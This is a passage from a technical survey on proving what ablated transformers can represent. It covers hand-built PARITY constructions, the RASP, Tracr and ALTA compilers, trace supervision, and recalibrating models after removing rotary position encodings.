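The loss of confidence follows from a lemma that Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). According to the lemma, changing one input token, other than the last, changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by $n$. The main steps of the proof are:

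1. Suppose all attention scores lie between $-A$ and $A$. The weight of any single position is then at most

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

2. A changed token affects other positions only through attention, so after one layer its effect on each of them is of order $1/n$.
3. Further layers can multiply this effect by constants, but the number of layers does not grow with $n$.

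Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but their final vectors differ by at most order $1/n$. A smooth output layer must therefore give them nearly equal probabilities when $n$ is large. Chiang and Cholak's output shrinks faster than the lemma requires, as $1/n^2$, because the equality test produces $1/n$ and the second attention step averages that over $n$ positions.

The lemma limits confidence but not accuracy. Hahn explains that proving comparable limits on the accuracy of softmax transformers would settle a major open problem in computational complexity. This is one reason a hand-built example is often easier to obtain than an impossibility proof.

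Hahn also points out that the lemma does not prevent low cross-entropy on inputs up to a fixed maximum length, provided the weights or the network can grow with that maximum. For the PARITY transformer, enlarging one weight in the output layer is enough. Multiplying $s$ by ten million gives an output of about $\pm 15$ at $n = 1{,}000$, and larger outputs for shorter strings. Since the specification of an ablated model usually includes a maximum length, this repair will often be enough.

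Scaling the output does not remove rounding errors. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The output $s$ is about the same size at $n = 5{,}000$, so errors in $k/n$ and $i/n$ could change its sign. The proof for all lengths assumes exact arithmetic, and the test covered strings of up to 1,000 bits.

Chiang and Cholak's own repair uses layer normalisation and works at every length, again in exact arithmetic. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector, which would disturb the variables. To prevent this, they store every value with its negative, which makes the mean zero and doubles the number of coordinates to 18. Normalisation then only rescales the vector, which does not affect the sign of the output.

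An extra layer sets every coordinate to zero except two, which hold $s$ and $-s$. Normalisation with $\epsilon = 0$ gives this vector a variance of exactly 1, however small $s$ is. With 18 coordinates, the two values become $\pm 3$, and the output layer can multiply them by any constant to reach the desired cross-entropy.

The repair depends on $\epsilon$ being exactly zero. A value of $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ becomes 3 with $\epsilon = 0$, but about 0.0005 with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common setting. In the measurements, a positive $\epsilon$ lowered the cross-entropy at first, but it still rose towards 1 bit as the length increased.

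### What the construction implies for an ablation

The query and key matrices in the first layer of the PARITY transformer are zero, so that layer's attention is a uniform average. An ablated transformer whose first-layer attention is fixed to a uniform average can therefore still represent a solution to PARITY.

The second layer does use query-key scores and positional information, which might suggest that these are necessary there. A small change to the construction shows that the scores are not. Let $p_i$ be $+1$ at even positions and $-1$ at odd ones, and replace the three ReLU units by six:

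$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \tfrac{k-i+j}{n} + p_i - 1\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\!\Big(0,\ \tfrac{k-i+j}{n} - p_i - 1\Big), \qquad j = -1, 0, 1.$$

At odd positions the term $p_i - 1$ equals $-2$, which switches off the first three units. At even positions $-p_i - 1$ switches off the other three. The MLP can now combine the units with the same factors as before and give the match a positive sign at odd positions and a negative sign at even ones. A uniform average in the second layer then produces

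$$s = \frac{(-1)^{k+1}}{n^2},$$

which has the correct sign for every $n$. For 101 it is $-1/16$. Both layers now have zero query and key matrices, so the MLP has taken over the work of the two heads.

This version also fits into a Frozen-QK encoder, although its query and key matrices are random rather than zero. A key matrix that maps 1,024 coordinates to 256 sends at least 768 independent directions to zero. With one such head in each of two layers, at least 512 independent directions give a zero key in both. The construction needs only eight, so the experimenter can store all its variables in these directions and set the value matrices of the other heads to zero. Every score in the two remaining heads is then zero whatever the queries are, so their attention is uniform. An unmasked two-layer Frozen-QK transformer of this size, with added position vectors and no layer normalisation, can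 therefore represent PARITY for every random draw of its frozen weights.

*Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) also sets the query and key matrices to zero, in a transformer without positional encodings whose attention covers a sliding window of recent tokens. This makes attention uniform, which yields each token's share of the window. For windows of up to $S$ tokens, on the order of $\log S$ bits of precision are enough to recover whether each token's count is odd or even.

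Positional encodings are thus not always necessary for PARITY either, even though Chiang and Cholak's construction would fail without them. The order of the bits doesn't affect the answer, and the construction uses the position numbers only to measure the count.

A hand-built model shows that its components are sufficient for a task, but not that each one is necessary, because another construction may work without some of them.

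### Later constructions with fewer artificial assumptions

Hand-built weights are evidence about an ablated model only if they fit its architecture. Chiang and Cholak's positional encoding contains $i/n$, where $i$ is the position and $n$ is the length of the string, so the vector for position 5 changes with the string's length. Most language models encode positions without using the total length, and a causal mask prevents most positions from accessing it.

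Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence at the cost of a third layer. They first show that uniform attention can compute any function $f(n)$ of the length if the positional encoding contains

$$p(1) = f(1), \qquad p(i) = i f(i) - (i-1) f(i-1).$$

When the terms up to $n$ are added, everything cancels except $n f(n)$, so their average is $f(n)$. With this method the first layer computes $\ln n$. The second layer uses it to give every 1 a relative weight of 1 and every 0 a relative weight of $\alpha/n$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant such as 0.01. For a string with at least one 1, the total share of attention on the 1s is

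$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha/k - \alpha/n}.$$

This number gives $1/k$, which the third layer compares with a positional value based on $1/i$. The attention scores are highest at $i = k$, and a large factor that depends on $n$ concentrates almost all attention there. The head averages $(-1)^i$, so its result is close to $+1$ for even counts and $-1$ for odd ones. The all-zero string needs a separate correction.

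The formula for $p(i)$ also shows that a freely chosen positional encoding can supply answers that the transformer does not compute. If $f(n)$ were defined as 1 when the $n$-th computer program eventually stops and $-1$ when it runs forever, the transformer would "solve" a problem that no algorithm can solve, because the positional encoding would already contain the answers. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend stating how hard it is to compute any length-dependent part of a construction. A hand-built control's positional encoding needs as much scrutiny as its weights.

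*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, compares the earlier constructions and adds a less artificial one:

| | Layers | Attention | Positional encoding | Layer normalisation | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Softmax | Depends on $n$ | Not needed | No |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | Softmax | Independent of $n$, no stated limit on its growth | Not needed | No |
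| Yang and colleagues | 2 | Hard | None, only a start token | Needed, with $\epsilon = 0$ | Yes |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Softmax | Independent of $n$, grows at most as a power of $i$ | Not needed | Either |

Hard attention puts all the attention weight on the highest-scoring positions. Gradient descent cannot train it in the usual way, so a construction that relies on it provides little evidence about a softmax model.

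The four-layer construction works with or without a causal mask because it needs attention only at the last position, which can access the whole string in both cases. Its layers do the following:

1. The first layer splits the string into an even number of interleaved parts and adds an extra 1 to each. The number of extra 1s is even, so they do not change the overall parity. They guarantee that every part contains at least one 1, and the splitting keeps the number of 1s in each part small compared with $n$.
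2. The second layer measures the share of attention on the 1s, much as in the three-layer version. It scales the result to a number $\gamma$ between 5 and 10.
3. To locate the count, the last layer needs a quantity that depends on both $k$ and a high power of $n$. An MLP of this kind cannot multiply two variables exactly, so the third layer obtains the product through attention. It gives position $i$ a weight proportional to $i^\gamma$ and averages $i^{10}$.
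4. In the fourth layer, the score at $i = k$ exceeds all others by a margin of order $n^6$. The average of $(-1)^i$ therefore comes very close to $+1$ or $-1$, and the final MLP combines the parities of the parts.

For long strings, the outputs for odd and even counts stay a fixed distance apart. This is consistent with Hahn's lemma because the positional encodings here grow with position, and the lemma gives a $1/n$ limit only if they stay bounded.

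Limiting the growth rate makes the construction more practical, but it still needs high precision. Near the position that matters, the fourth layer may have to subtract terms of order $n^9$ to get a difference of order $n^6$. At $n = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants, this takes about nine significant digits, while a 32-bit floating-point number has about seven.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that one layer cannot compute PARITY at all lengths. Chiang and Cholak's example does so with two layers, so two is the minimum depth. An ablation that reduces a transformer to one layer therefore leaves it unable to represent a solution for all lengths. These results do not show that two layers are enough under the more realistic conditions of the four-layer construction.

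### What hand-building costs

Writing weights by hand requires an algorithm that someone already understands. For PARITY the algorithm is elementary, but fitting it to a transformer was still a research problem. Yang and colleagues describe the learning curve as steep, partly because the techniques are scattered across papers with different notation and assumptions about the architecture.

The weights also have to be very accurate. In Chiang and Cholak's model, a small change to the single weight that computes $k/n$ ruins the solution. Each step in an algorithm adds weights to set and approximations to control, so writing weights by hand suits tasks with a short, exact description, such as retrieval, addition or bracket matching.

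Hand-building does not scale to natural language, because nobody has an explicit algorithm that predicts text as well as a trained model does. The experimenter has to take the weights from a trained model instead. If the algorithm is known but setting every matrix by hand would take too long, a compiler can set them.

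## Compiling a program into weights

Using a compiler to set the matrices also makes the control easier to adapt, because a different ablation may require changing only a few lines of the program.

### RASP and Tracr

RASP is a programming language for transformers that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021. It has three main operations:

- An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
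- Select compares a value at each position with a value at every other position. The result is a table of 0s and 1s, which corresponds to an attention matrix.
- Aggregate averages a value over the selected positions. Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head.

One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input *xacx*, an elementwise step replaces each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, select picks that position and all earlier ones, and aggregate averages the values there, giving 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

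RASP itself does not produce weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, added a compiler that does. It works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head from a library of ready-made parts.
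4. Assign the parts to layers so that every variable is ready before a later part needs it.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

For the program above, Tracr produces a network with 14 coordinates in the residual stream, 12 of which hold the input. The program needs only one MLP followed by one attention head. Because attention comes before the MLP in every layer, the network has two layers, each with one head and one MLP. The first layer's head and the second layer's MLP do nothing.

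Tracr has two drawbacks for larger programs. It has no loops, and it encodes an MLP function of several variables as a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values. The table for a function of ten variables with ten values each would need ten billion entries.

### How ALTA represents a program

ALTA, the language of Shaw and colleagues, adds loops and replaces the lookup tables with rules. Each element of a program has a direct counterpart in the transformer:

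| In the program | In the transformer |
|---|---|
| Categorical variable with $m$ possible values | $m$ coordinates, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0 (a one-hot code) |
| Numerical variable | One coordinate |
| Attention head, which names a query, a key and a value variable | Matrices that compare the query with the keys and copy the matching value to an output variable |
| Transition rule, such as "if A = 1 and B = 0, set A to 0" | One hidden unit of the MLP |
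| Loop | The same attention and MLP weights in every layer |

A head gives a score of 100 to positions whose key equals the query and 0 to all others. After the softmax, a position that does not match has about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ times the weight of one that does, so almost all the attention goes to matching positions. If the value is categorical, each query must match exactly one key. If a query matches no key or more than one, the head's output is undefined, and ALTA's interpreter, which runs programs without compiling them, reports an error if a later step uses that output.

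The experimenter can write the MLP as an ordinary Python function, and ALTA then derives the rules by trying every combination of variable values. This takes too long for larger programs, so ALTA also lets the experimenter write the rules directly.

The number of layers can depend on the input. A variable in the program can mark a position as finished, and the transformer repeats its layer until all positions are finished. This design is called a Universal Transformer.

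### The parity program on 1, 0, 1

One of ALTA's example programs computes PARITY by passing a running result from left to right. Each position has a *parity* bit, which starts as the input bit, and a *done* bit, which starts as 1 at position 0 and as 0 elsewhere. Two more variables hold the position's index and its left neighbour's index. Position 0 has no left neighbour, so it uses its own index for both.

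In every layer, two heads fetch *parity* and *done* from the left neighbour. If a position is not done but its neighbour is, the MLP replaces *parity* by the exclusive or of the two parity bits, which is 1 when they differ, and sets *done* to 1. For the string 101 the variables change as follows, with each cell showing *parity* and then *done*:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
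| Start | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Fetched in layer 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Fetched in layer 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The last position ends with parity 0, which is correct because 101 contains two 1s. A string of $N$ bits takes $N - 1$ layers. Further layers change nothing, since every position is done.

The MLP needs seven rules. At position 2 in layer 2, the active parity rule has four conditions: the position is not done, its neighbour is, and both parity bits are 1. The hidden unit for this rule computes

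$$h = \min(1, \max(0,\; z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 - 3)),$$

where each $z$ is the coordinate for one condition. The unit is 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Its output weights subtract 1 from the coordinate for "parity = 1" and add 1 to the coordinate for "parity = 0".

A second parity rule covers the case where the neighbour's bit is 1 and the position's own bit is 0. If the neighbour's bit is 0, the parity doesn't change, so it needs no rule. One more rule sets *done*, and the remaining four clear the values that the heads fetched. Without these four rules, the next layer would add new values on top of the old ones.

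### Compiling for an ablated target

To test an ablated transformer, the experimenter needs a program that does without the missing part. Shaw and colleagues wrote three programs for PARITY, which suit different targets:

| Program | Positional information | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential (Absolute), described above | A separate vector for each position | Grows with the length |
| Sequential (Relative) | A mask that lets a head attend only to the left neighbour | Grows with the length |
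| Sum + Modulo | None | 1 |

Sum + Modulo can be compiled into an encoder without positional encodings, because ALTA needs positional embeddings only when a variable's initial value depends on position, and none of this program's variables do. The program puts a START token before the string, and its single attention head attends equally to START and to every 1. The head averages a variable that is 1 at START and 0 elsewhere. If the string contains $k$ 1s, the average is $1/(k+1)$, from which the MLP finds $k$ and then its parity. For the string 101, the average is ⅓, so $k = 2$.

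The MLP needs separate rules for each possible count of 1s, so a network of fixed size only works up to some maximum count. This is consistent with the proof that no one-layer transformer computes PARITY at all lengths. The program for counts up to 20 has 31 rules, which matches 10 rules for the odd counts plus 21 that clear the head's output, one for each count from 0 to 20.

Sequential (Relative) also needs no position vectors, but the target must support relative masks. ALTA compiles these masks into biases added to the attention scores according to the distance between two positions. The masks are optional, and a target without these biases needs a different program.

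A target with fixed uniform attention can use a variant of Sum + Modulo. If the query and key variables have the same constant value everywhere, a head averages all positions equally. Two such heads can produce $k/n$ and $1/n$, where $n$ is the length including START. Together these determine $k$, but the MLP needs a rule for every combination of length and odd $k$. For strings of up to 20 bits there are 110 combinations, plus the rules that clear the heads' outputs. The task is therefore still possible with fixed attention, but it requires a wider MLP.

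ALTA sets the query and key matrices, so the weights it produces do not fit a Frozen-QK model directly. The uniform-attention variant can still be used after a change of coordinates. The experimenter moves all the variables into directions that the frozen key matrices map to zero, as in the hand-built PARITY network, and adjusts the embeddings, value matrices and MLPs to match.

Depth is often the tightest limit. A two-layer target model can run Sequential (Absolute) only on strings of up to three bits, whereas Sum + Modulo needs one layer at any length. If the first program does not fit, a different algorithm for the same task may fit.

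### Making the compiled network match the trained one

ALTA's output differs from an ordinary transformer in several ways, and the experimenter has to remove these differences before the proof covers the model that failed to train:

| ALTA's output | Usual trained transformer | How to convert |
|---|---|---|
| No layer normalisation | Layer normalisation before attention and MLP | Set its scale and shift to cancel it, as explained below |
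| MLP units clipped to between 0 and 1 | ReLU | Use two units: $\max(0,z) - \max(0,z-1)$ |
| Four-layer MLP | Two-layer MLP | Omit the first two layers if all variables are categorical; otherwise spread the MLP over two transformer layers |
| Attention scores used as they are | Scores divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ | Multiply the queries by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ |
| Same weights in every layer | Separate weights for each layer | Copy the weights into every layer |

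The first two layers of ALTA's MLP only convert numerical and set-valued variables into one-hot codes. The sequential parity programs have no such variables, so a two-layer MLP with 14 ReLU units is enough for them.

Layer normalisation is easy to cancel when all variables are categorical. For strings of three bits, the vector that the MLP reads in Sequential (Absolute) has 14 coordinates. Exactly six are 1 and the rest are 0, because there are four variables and two head outputs. The mean is therefore always 6/14, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is always about 0.49. Most implementations end with a trainable scale and shift, and setting these to 0.49 and 0.43 restores the original vector. A positive $\epsilon$ changes the required scale only slightly. The normalisation before attention needs different constants, because the head outputs are still empty there.

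This doesn't work for Sum + Modulo, whose numerical variable changes the mean and standard deviation from one input to the next. In such cases it may be simpler to remove layer normalisation from the trained model. If the ablated transformer also fails to train without it, the compiled network can serve as the control for that version.

The scaling of attention scores is easy to overlook. A head with 256-dimensional keys divides its scores by 16, so a score of 100 becomes 6.25. The matching position, out of 61, would then receive only about 90% of the attention.

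The output may also need scaling. ALTA's final scores are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other, so the correct answer has a probability of 73% and the cross-entropy is 0.45 bits. Multiplying the output matrix by 10 reduces the cross-entropy to less than 0.0001 bits. This holds at every length for the sequential programs, whereas Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network becomes less confident as strings grow. Hahn's lemma doesn't rule this out because it applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers.

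A compiled network can also fail when its number format rounds values. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story-writing network into the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, which runs in bfloat16. This format represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly but skips some outside that range, so they trained the small network under restrictions that keep every intermediate value within it. When they rounded every value in the compiled circuit to bfloat16, its output matched that of a separate whole-number version in runs of 300 characters.

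LM² shows that compiled weights can work inside a pretrained model, Qwen3.5, although this model combines attention with another type of layer. The result is not evidence about what the original model could represent, because the compiler added 40 layers before the existing 24 and widened the residual stream from 1,024 to 5,632 coordinates.

### Training on the program's intermediate steps

A program can also help to explain why training misses a solution. Shaw and colleagues use a method called trace supervision, which trains the network on the program's intermediate steps:

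1. Run the program on every training input and record all variables before and after each MLP step.
2. Train an MLP to turn each recorded "before" vector into the matching "after" vector.
3. Take all the other weights from the compiler and test the combined transformer.

This procedure never trains the attention or embeddings. If it succeeds, the training data are enough to learn the rules, but the whole transformer might still not learn the task from random weights.

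For PARITY, the training strings had up to 20 bits and the test strings up to 40. The table compares trace supervision with ordinary training on inputs and answers. Its ranges cover models with 8 or 40 layers, with and without shared weights.

| | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of Sequential (Relative) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traces of Sequential (Absolute) | 100% | 52% | 51% |
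| Traces of Sum + Modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Ordinary training, relative positions | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| Ordinary training, absolute positions | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |

All three programs get every test string right when compiled in full, so the errors come from learning. Traces of Sequential (Absolute) don't cover positions beyond the 20th. Traces of Sum + Modulo don't cover counts above 20, but the trained network can still handle a longer string if it has few enough 1s. In Sequential (Relative), short strings already use every rule.

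With relative positions, ordinary training produced models that behaved like Sum + Modulo. They did well on longer strings only when the number of 1s had occurred in training. For other numbers of 1s, they gave the same answer to every string with the same count, and it was often wrong. A 40-layer model with shared weights has enough layers for Sequential (Relative), which would have generalised to the longer test strings, but training did not find it. The models' behaviour thus matched the program that needs fewer layers, even though it has 31 rules and Sequential (Relative) has only 7.

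### Testing whether the data determine the program

The minimality test from the first section predicts such failures without training a model. A set of ALTA rules passes if every rule, and every condition within a rule, affects at least one MLP step on the training set. If the set fails, some weights remain undetermined.

Shaw and colleagues also prove a converse for the compiled MLP. They consider a loss that adds up the absolute errors on the traces and $\alpha$ times the absolute size of every weight, with $0 < \alpha < 1$. If the rules are minimal, changing any single compiled weight slightly will raise this loss. The argument considers three cases:

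1. If a weight is zero, any change increases the size penalty and cannot reduce the error, which is already zero.
2. If a weight is not zero and moves towards zero by a small amount $\delta$, the penalty falls by $\alpha\delta$. Minimality guarantees that the error rises by at least $\delta$ on some example, which outweighs the saving.
3. If it moves away from zero, the penalty rises by $\alpha\delta$ and the error cannot fall.

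The theorem covers only changes to one MLP weight at a time, so it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the solution.

Shaw and colleagues apply a simpler version of the test. They delete every rule that never applies in training and reset the embeddings of tokens and positions that never occur. Then they run the reduced program on the test set. If it fails, the training data did not determine the full program. For all three parity programs, the reduced versions succeeded and failed on the same kinds of strings as the networks trained on traces.

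### Addition and SCAN

ALTA's addition program works through the digits from right to left, as in written arithmetic. One layer sets pointers to the last digit of each number. Each following layer adds two digits and the carry, writes one digit of the result and moves the pointers left. For 34 + 56, the first of these layers writes 0 and carries 1, and the next writes 9. A final layer writes any remaining carry.

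The program uses 884 rules, six heads and relative positions, and it takes $N + 2$ layers to handle numbers of up to $N$ digits. The compiled network was correct on all sampled pairs of numbers with 1 to 50 digits. The program still works at any length when it keeps only the rules that occur with numbers of up to three digits, so short examples contain all the rules it needs.

SCAN is a set of tasks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. Its harder test sets contain longer commands or new combinations of familiar parts. ALTA's program first works out the grammatical structure of a command and then uses it to produce the actions. The program solves every example with 13 heads and up to 512 layers. Its variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations, but the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units because the rules include only the variables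 that matter.

Ordinary training did much worse. Shaw and colleagues trained models with 2 to 256 layers in both the encoder and the decoder, the part that produces the output. The table shows the range of test accuracies for each positional encoding.

| Test set | Relative positions | Absolute positions |
|---|---|---|
| Longer outputs | 5–11% | 4–9% |
| New combinations, set 1 | 2–5% | 1–5% |
| New combinations, set 2 | 3–13% | 1–6% |
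| New combinations, set 3 | 2–12% | 1–5% |

All the models fitted the training data, even with two layers, and extra layers did not help. The reduced version of the ALTA program scores 100% on these test sets, so the training examples contain every rule the program needs. But the examples do not rule out other solutions that fit them and fail on the tests.

The compiled SCAN network shows that a transformer can represent the solution, but it is not a strict capacity control for the trained models, because such a control would have to fit their size and format. The compiled network has only an encoder and uses extra "memory" tokens as working space. The trained models had a separate decoder, and their MLPs had 512 hidden units, which may be too few for the program.

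### Compiled and learned algorithms in graph networks

*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compares compiled and learned algorithms in graph attention networks, which resemble transformers except that each node of a graph attends only to its neighbours. The study trained these networks on three standard algorithms: breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level; depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before turning back; and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths. Accuracy is measured on graphs larger than those in training and averaged over many runs.

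| | Trained with intermediate steps | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

Intermediate steps did not help here, unlike in the experiments with Sequential (Relative). One likely reason is that ALTA's compiler supplied the attention and the variable encoding, whereas the graph networks had to learn everything.

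Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that gradient descent learns shallow, parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones. Depth-first search has to run step by step, and it remained hard to learn even with simplified intermediate steps. The models reached about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training but failed on larger ones. The paper describes compiled weights only for the other two algorithms, so it has no control to show whether the architecture could represent a depth-first search that works on larger graphs.

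To make compilation easier, the study also added components to the network, including one that feeds edge lengths directly into the node states. Weights that use these components don't show that the original network can represent the solution. The same applies to an ablated transformer if the compiler adds a bias or a layer that the failed model did not have.

### Weights written by a language model

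In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small network in a single reply, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's networks for the game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 points in three runs, compared with 517 in the original report. These networks have two hidden layers of 32 units and are not transformers.

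Astra seems to design a set of rules and translate them into weights, much as a compiler does. Two language models each turned one of its Breakout networks back into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra's networks for a mirrored version of Breakout scored about as well as those for the standard game, so Astra was probably not recalling weights from its training data.

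Astra did much worse on handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program. Its networks classified 49.6% of the images correctly. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0%, and a trained network with the same architecture reached 96.7%. The architecture can therefore represent a much better solution, so the low score reflects a limit of Astra's method.

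A language model might therefore be able to write the weights for an ablated transformer, but neither team tested this. The weights would probably still depend on an algorithm that a person or the language model can state explicitly.

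## Removing a component from a trained model and repairing the rest

For a task with no known algorithm, such as predicting natural language, the experimenter can copy a trained full model's weights into the ablated transformer and then train it briefly to repair the damage. This brief training is called recalibration. If the repaired model reaches the full model's loss, that proves the ablated transformer can represent a solution that good, even if nobody knows what algorithm it uses.

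Positional encodings make a good worked example because all the evidence is available: a construction, copied weights, and training runs from random values.

### The procedure

The control needs three models, trained on the same data with the same batch size and optimiser:

1. Train the full model for $B_1$ steps.
2. Copy its weights into the ablated transformer and measure the loss before any further training.
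3. Recalibrate the ablated transformer for $B_2$ steps, with the component absent throughout.
4. Train a second ablated transformer from random weights for $B_1 + B_2$ steps.
5. Continue training the full model until it has also had $B_1 + B_2$ steps.

Call the final losses $L_{\text{copy}}$, $L_{\text{scratch}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$, and choose a tolerance $\delta$ in advance. The result to look for is

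$$L_{\text{copy}} \le L_{\text{full}} + \delta < L_{\text{scratch}}.$$

The first inequality shows that the ablated transformer can represent a solution that matches the full model within $\delta$. The second shows that training from scratch on the same budget did not find such a solution.

The budgets have to match because language models keep improving with more data. A from-scratch run of only $B_2$ steps would perform worse because it was trained on less text. If the recalibrated model had more total training than the full model, it could outperform the full model because of the extra text.

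The loss in step 2 measures how much the copied weights relied on the component, so it can be very high even if a good solution exists. A failed recalibration is inconclusive too, since it is another training run and may miss a solution as the first one did.

### Recovering position from the causal mask

A causal transformer without positional encodings (NoPE) can compute each token's position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves this by specifying the weights of one attention head. The inputs begin with a special start token, and every token vector reserves three coordinates. The first is always 1, the second is 1 only for the start token, and the third is empty. The keys depend only on the first coordinate, so the head averages evenly over the tokens it can attend to, as in the first layer of the PARITY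 network. The causal mask limits position $t$ to $t$ tokens, counting the start token as position 1, so the average of the second coordinate is $1/t$. The head writes this into the third coordinate, and the MLP converts $1/t$ into $t$.

At position 5, the head averages the values 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 to get 0.2, and the MLP turns 0.2 into 5. About $N$ ReLU units are enough to do this for inputs of up to $N$ tokens, because straight segments can join the $N$ required points.

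Later layers can use these numbers to attend by distance. If the query at position $t$ contains $(1, -t)$ and the key at position $i$ contains $(i, 1)$, their dot product is $i - t$. For a query at position 5, the keys at positions 3, 4 and 5 score −2, −1 and 0, so the head gives more weight to recent tokens.

The same idea gives a head that attends to the previous token. Let the MLP write $i^2$ as well as $i$, and use the query $(2(t-1), -1)$ with the key $(i, i^2)$. The score is

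$$2i(t-1) - i^2 = (t-1)^2 - \big(i-(t-1)\big)^2,$$

which is highest at $i = t-1$. From position 5, positions 3, 4 and 5 score 15, 16 and 15, and larger queries widen the margin. With the two-step lookup for induction heads described earlier, three layers can find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, provided there was only one such occurrence and the inputs have a maximum length. An encoder without a causal mask or positional encodings could not do this at any depth.

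The construction needs enough numerical precision to distinguish positions. Near position 1,000, neighbouring values of $1/t$ differ by about one millionth, while neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are almost eight times as far apart. Rounding the head's output to bfloat16 would therefore make groups of seven or eight positions indistinguishable. In 32-bit floating point, the positions stay distinct.

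Kazemnejad and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can potentially learn to recover positions, but their proof shows only that suitable weights exist. When they compared attention patterns in trained models, NoPE's were most similar to those of a model with a learned bias for each distance between tokens, and least similar to those of models that encode absolute positions or rotate queries and keys. The trained NoPE model may therefore use position differently from the one constructed in the proof.

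Some solutions also seem hard to find by training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports that NoPE transformers generalised poorly to longer inputs on the induction heads task, despite an extensive search over training settings.

### Why a string of identical tokens gives no position

Proposition 3.2 of *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the construction. The paper proves that a NoPE transformer produces the same output at every position if all its input tokens are identical. Attention can then only average equal vectors, as in the earlier counterexample to Theorem 5.1 of Dong and colleagues, so every layer passes identical vectors to the next.

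The construction is consistent with Proposition 3.2 because the proposition assumes that all tokens are identical, while the construction assumes a start token that differs from the rest. The table shows the output of the position-finding head in both cases.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token, then four identical tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Five identical ordinary tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

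A claim about what a transformer without positional encodings (NoPE) can represent should state whether inputs begin with a unique token. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the instructions at the start of a prompt can serve the same purpose as that token.

Ordinary text also contains a statistical trace of position, because later positions average over more tokens, and an average over many different vectors varies less than an average over a few. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) cites a proof that, in an untrained NoPE model, the variance of the internal vectors falls with position. If all tokens are identical, the vectors do not vary, and this trace disappears too.

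The limitation in Proposition 3.2 also applies to most current language models, so it does not put NoPE at a disadvantage to them. These models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position but leave the values unchanged. Gelberg and colleagues point out in a remark that identical tokens therefore still produce identical outputs.

### Removing rotary encodings late in training

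RoPE is convenient for this control because it has no trainable weights. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation matrix. Replacing $R$ by the identity matrix turns the model into NoPE, and all the trained weights fit without any change of shape.

Gelberg and colleagues call their method DroPE. They trained a RoPE transformer with 494 million parameters on web text for 14,000 steps, removed the rotations from every layer at once, and trained for 2,000 more steps. Each step used about a million tokens, for a total of 16.8 billion. For comparison, they trained one model with RoPE and another without it for all 16,000 steps, and removed RoPE from a third model halfway through training.

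| Encodings removed | Steps without encodings | Validation perplexity | Extra cross-entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (NoPE from scratch) | 16,000 | 23.77 | 0.090 |
| After 8,000 steps | 8,000 | 22.42 | 0.032 |
| After 14,000 steps | 2,000 | 21.73 | 0.0005 |
| Never (RoPE throughout) | 0 | 21.72 | 0 |

The last column is the difference in log perplexity from the model that kept RoPE, in nats (the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithm is natural). The last model never dropped the encodings, although the paper labels it "DroPE @ 16K" and at one point describes it as dropping them at the very end of pretraining. The model's result therefore does not show that a model can do without recalibration.

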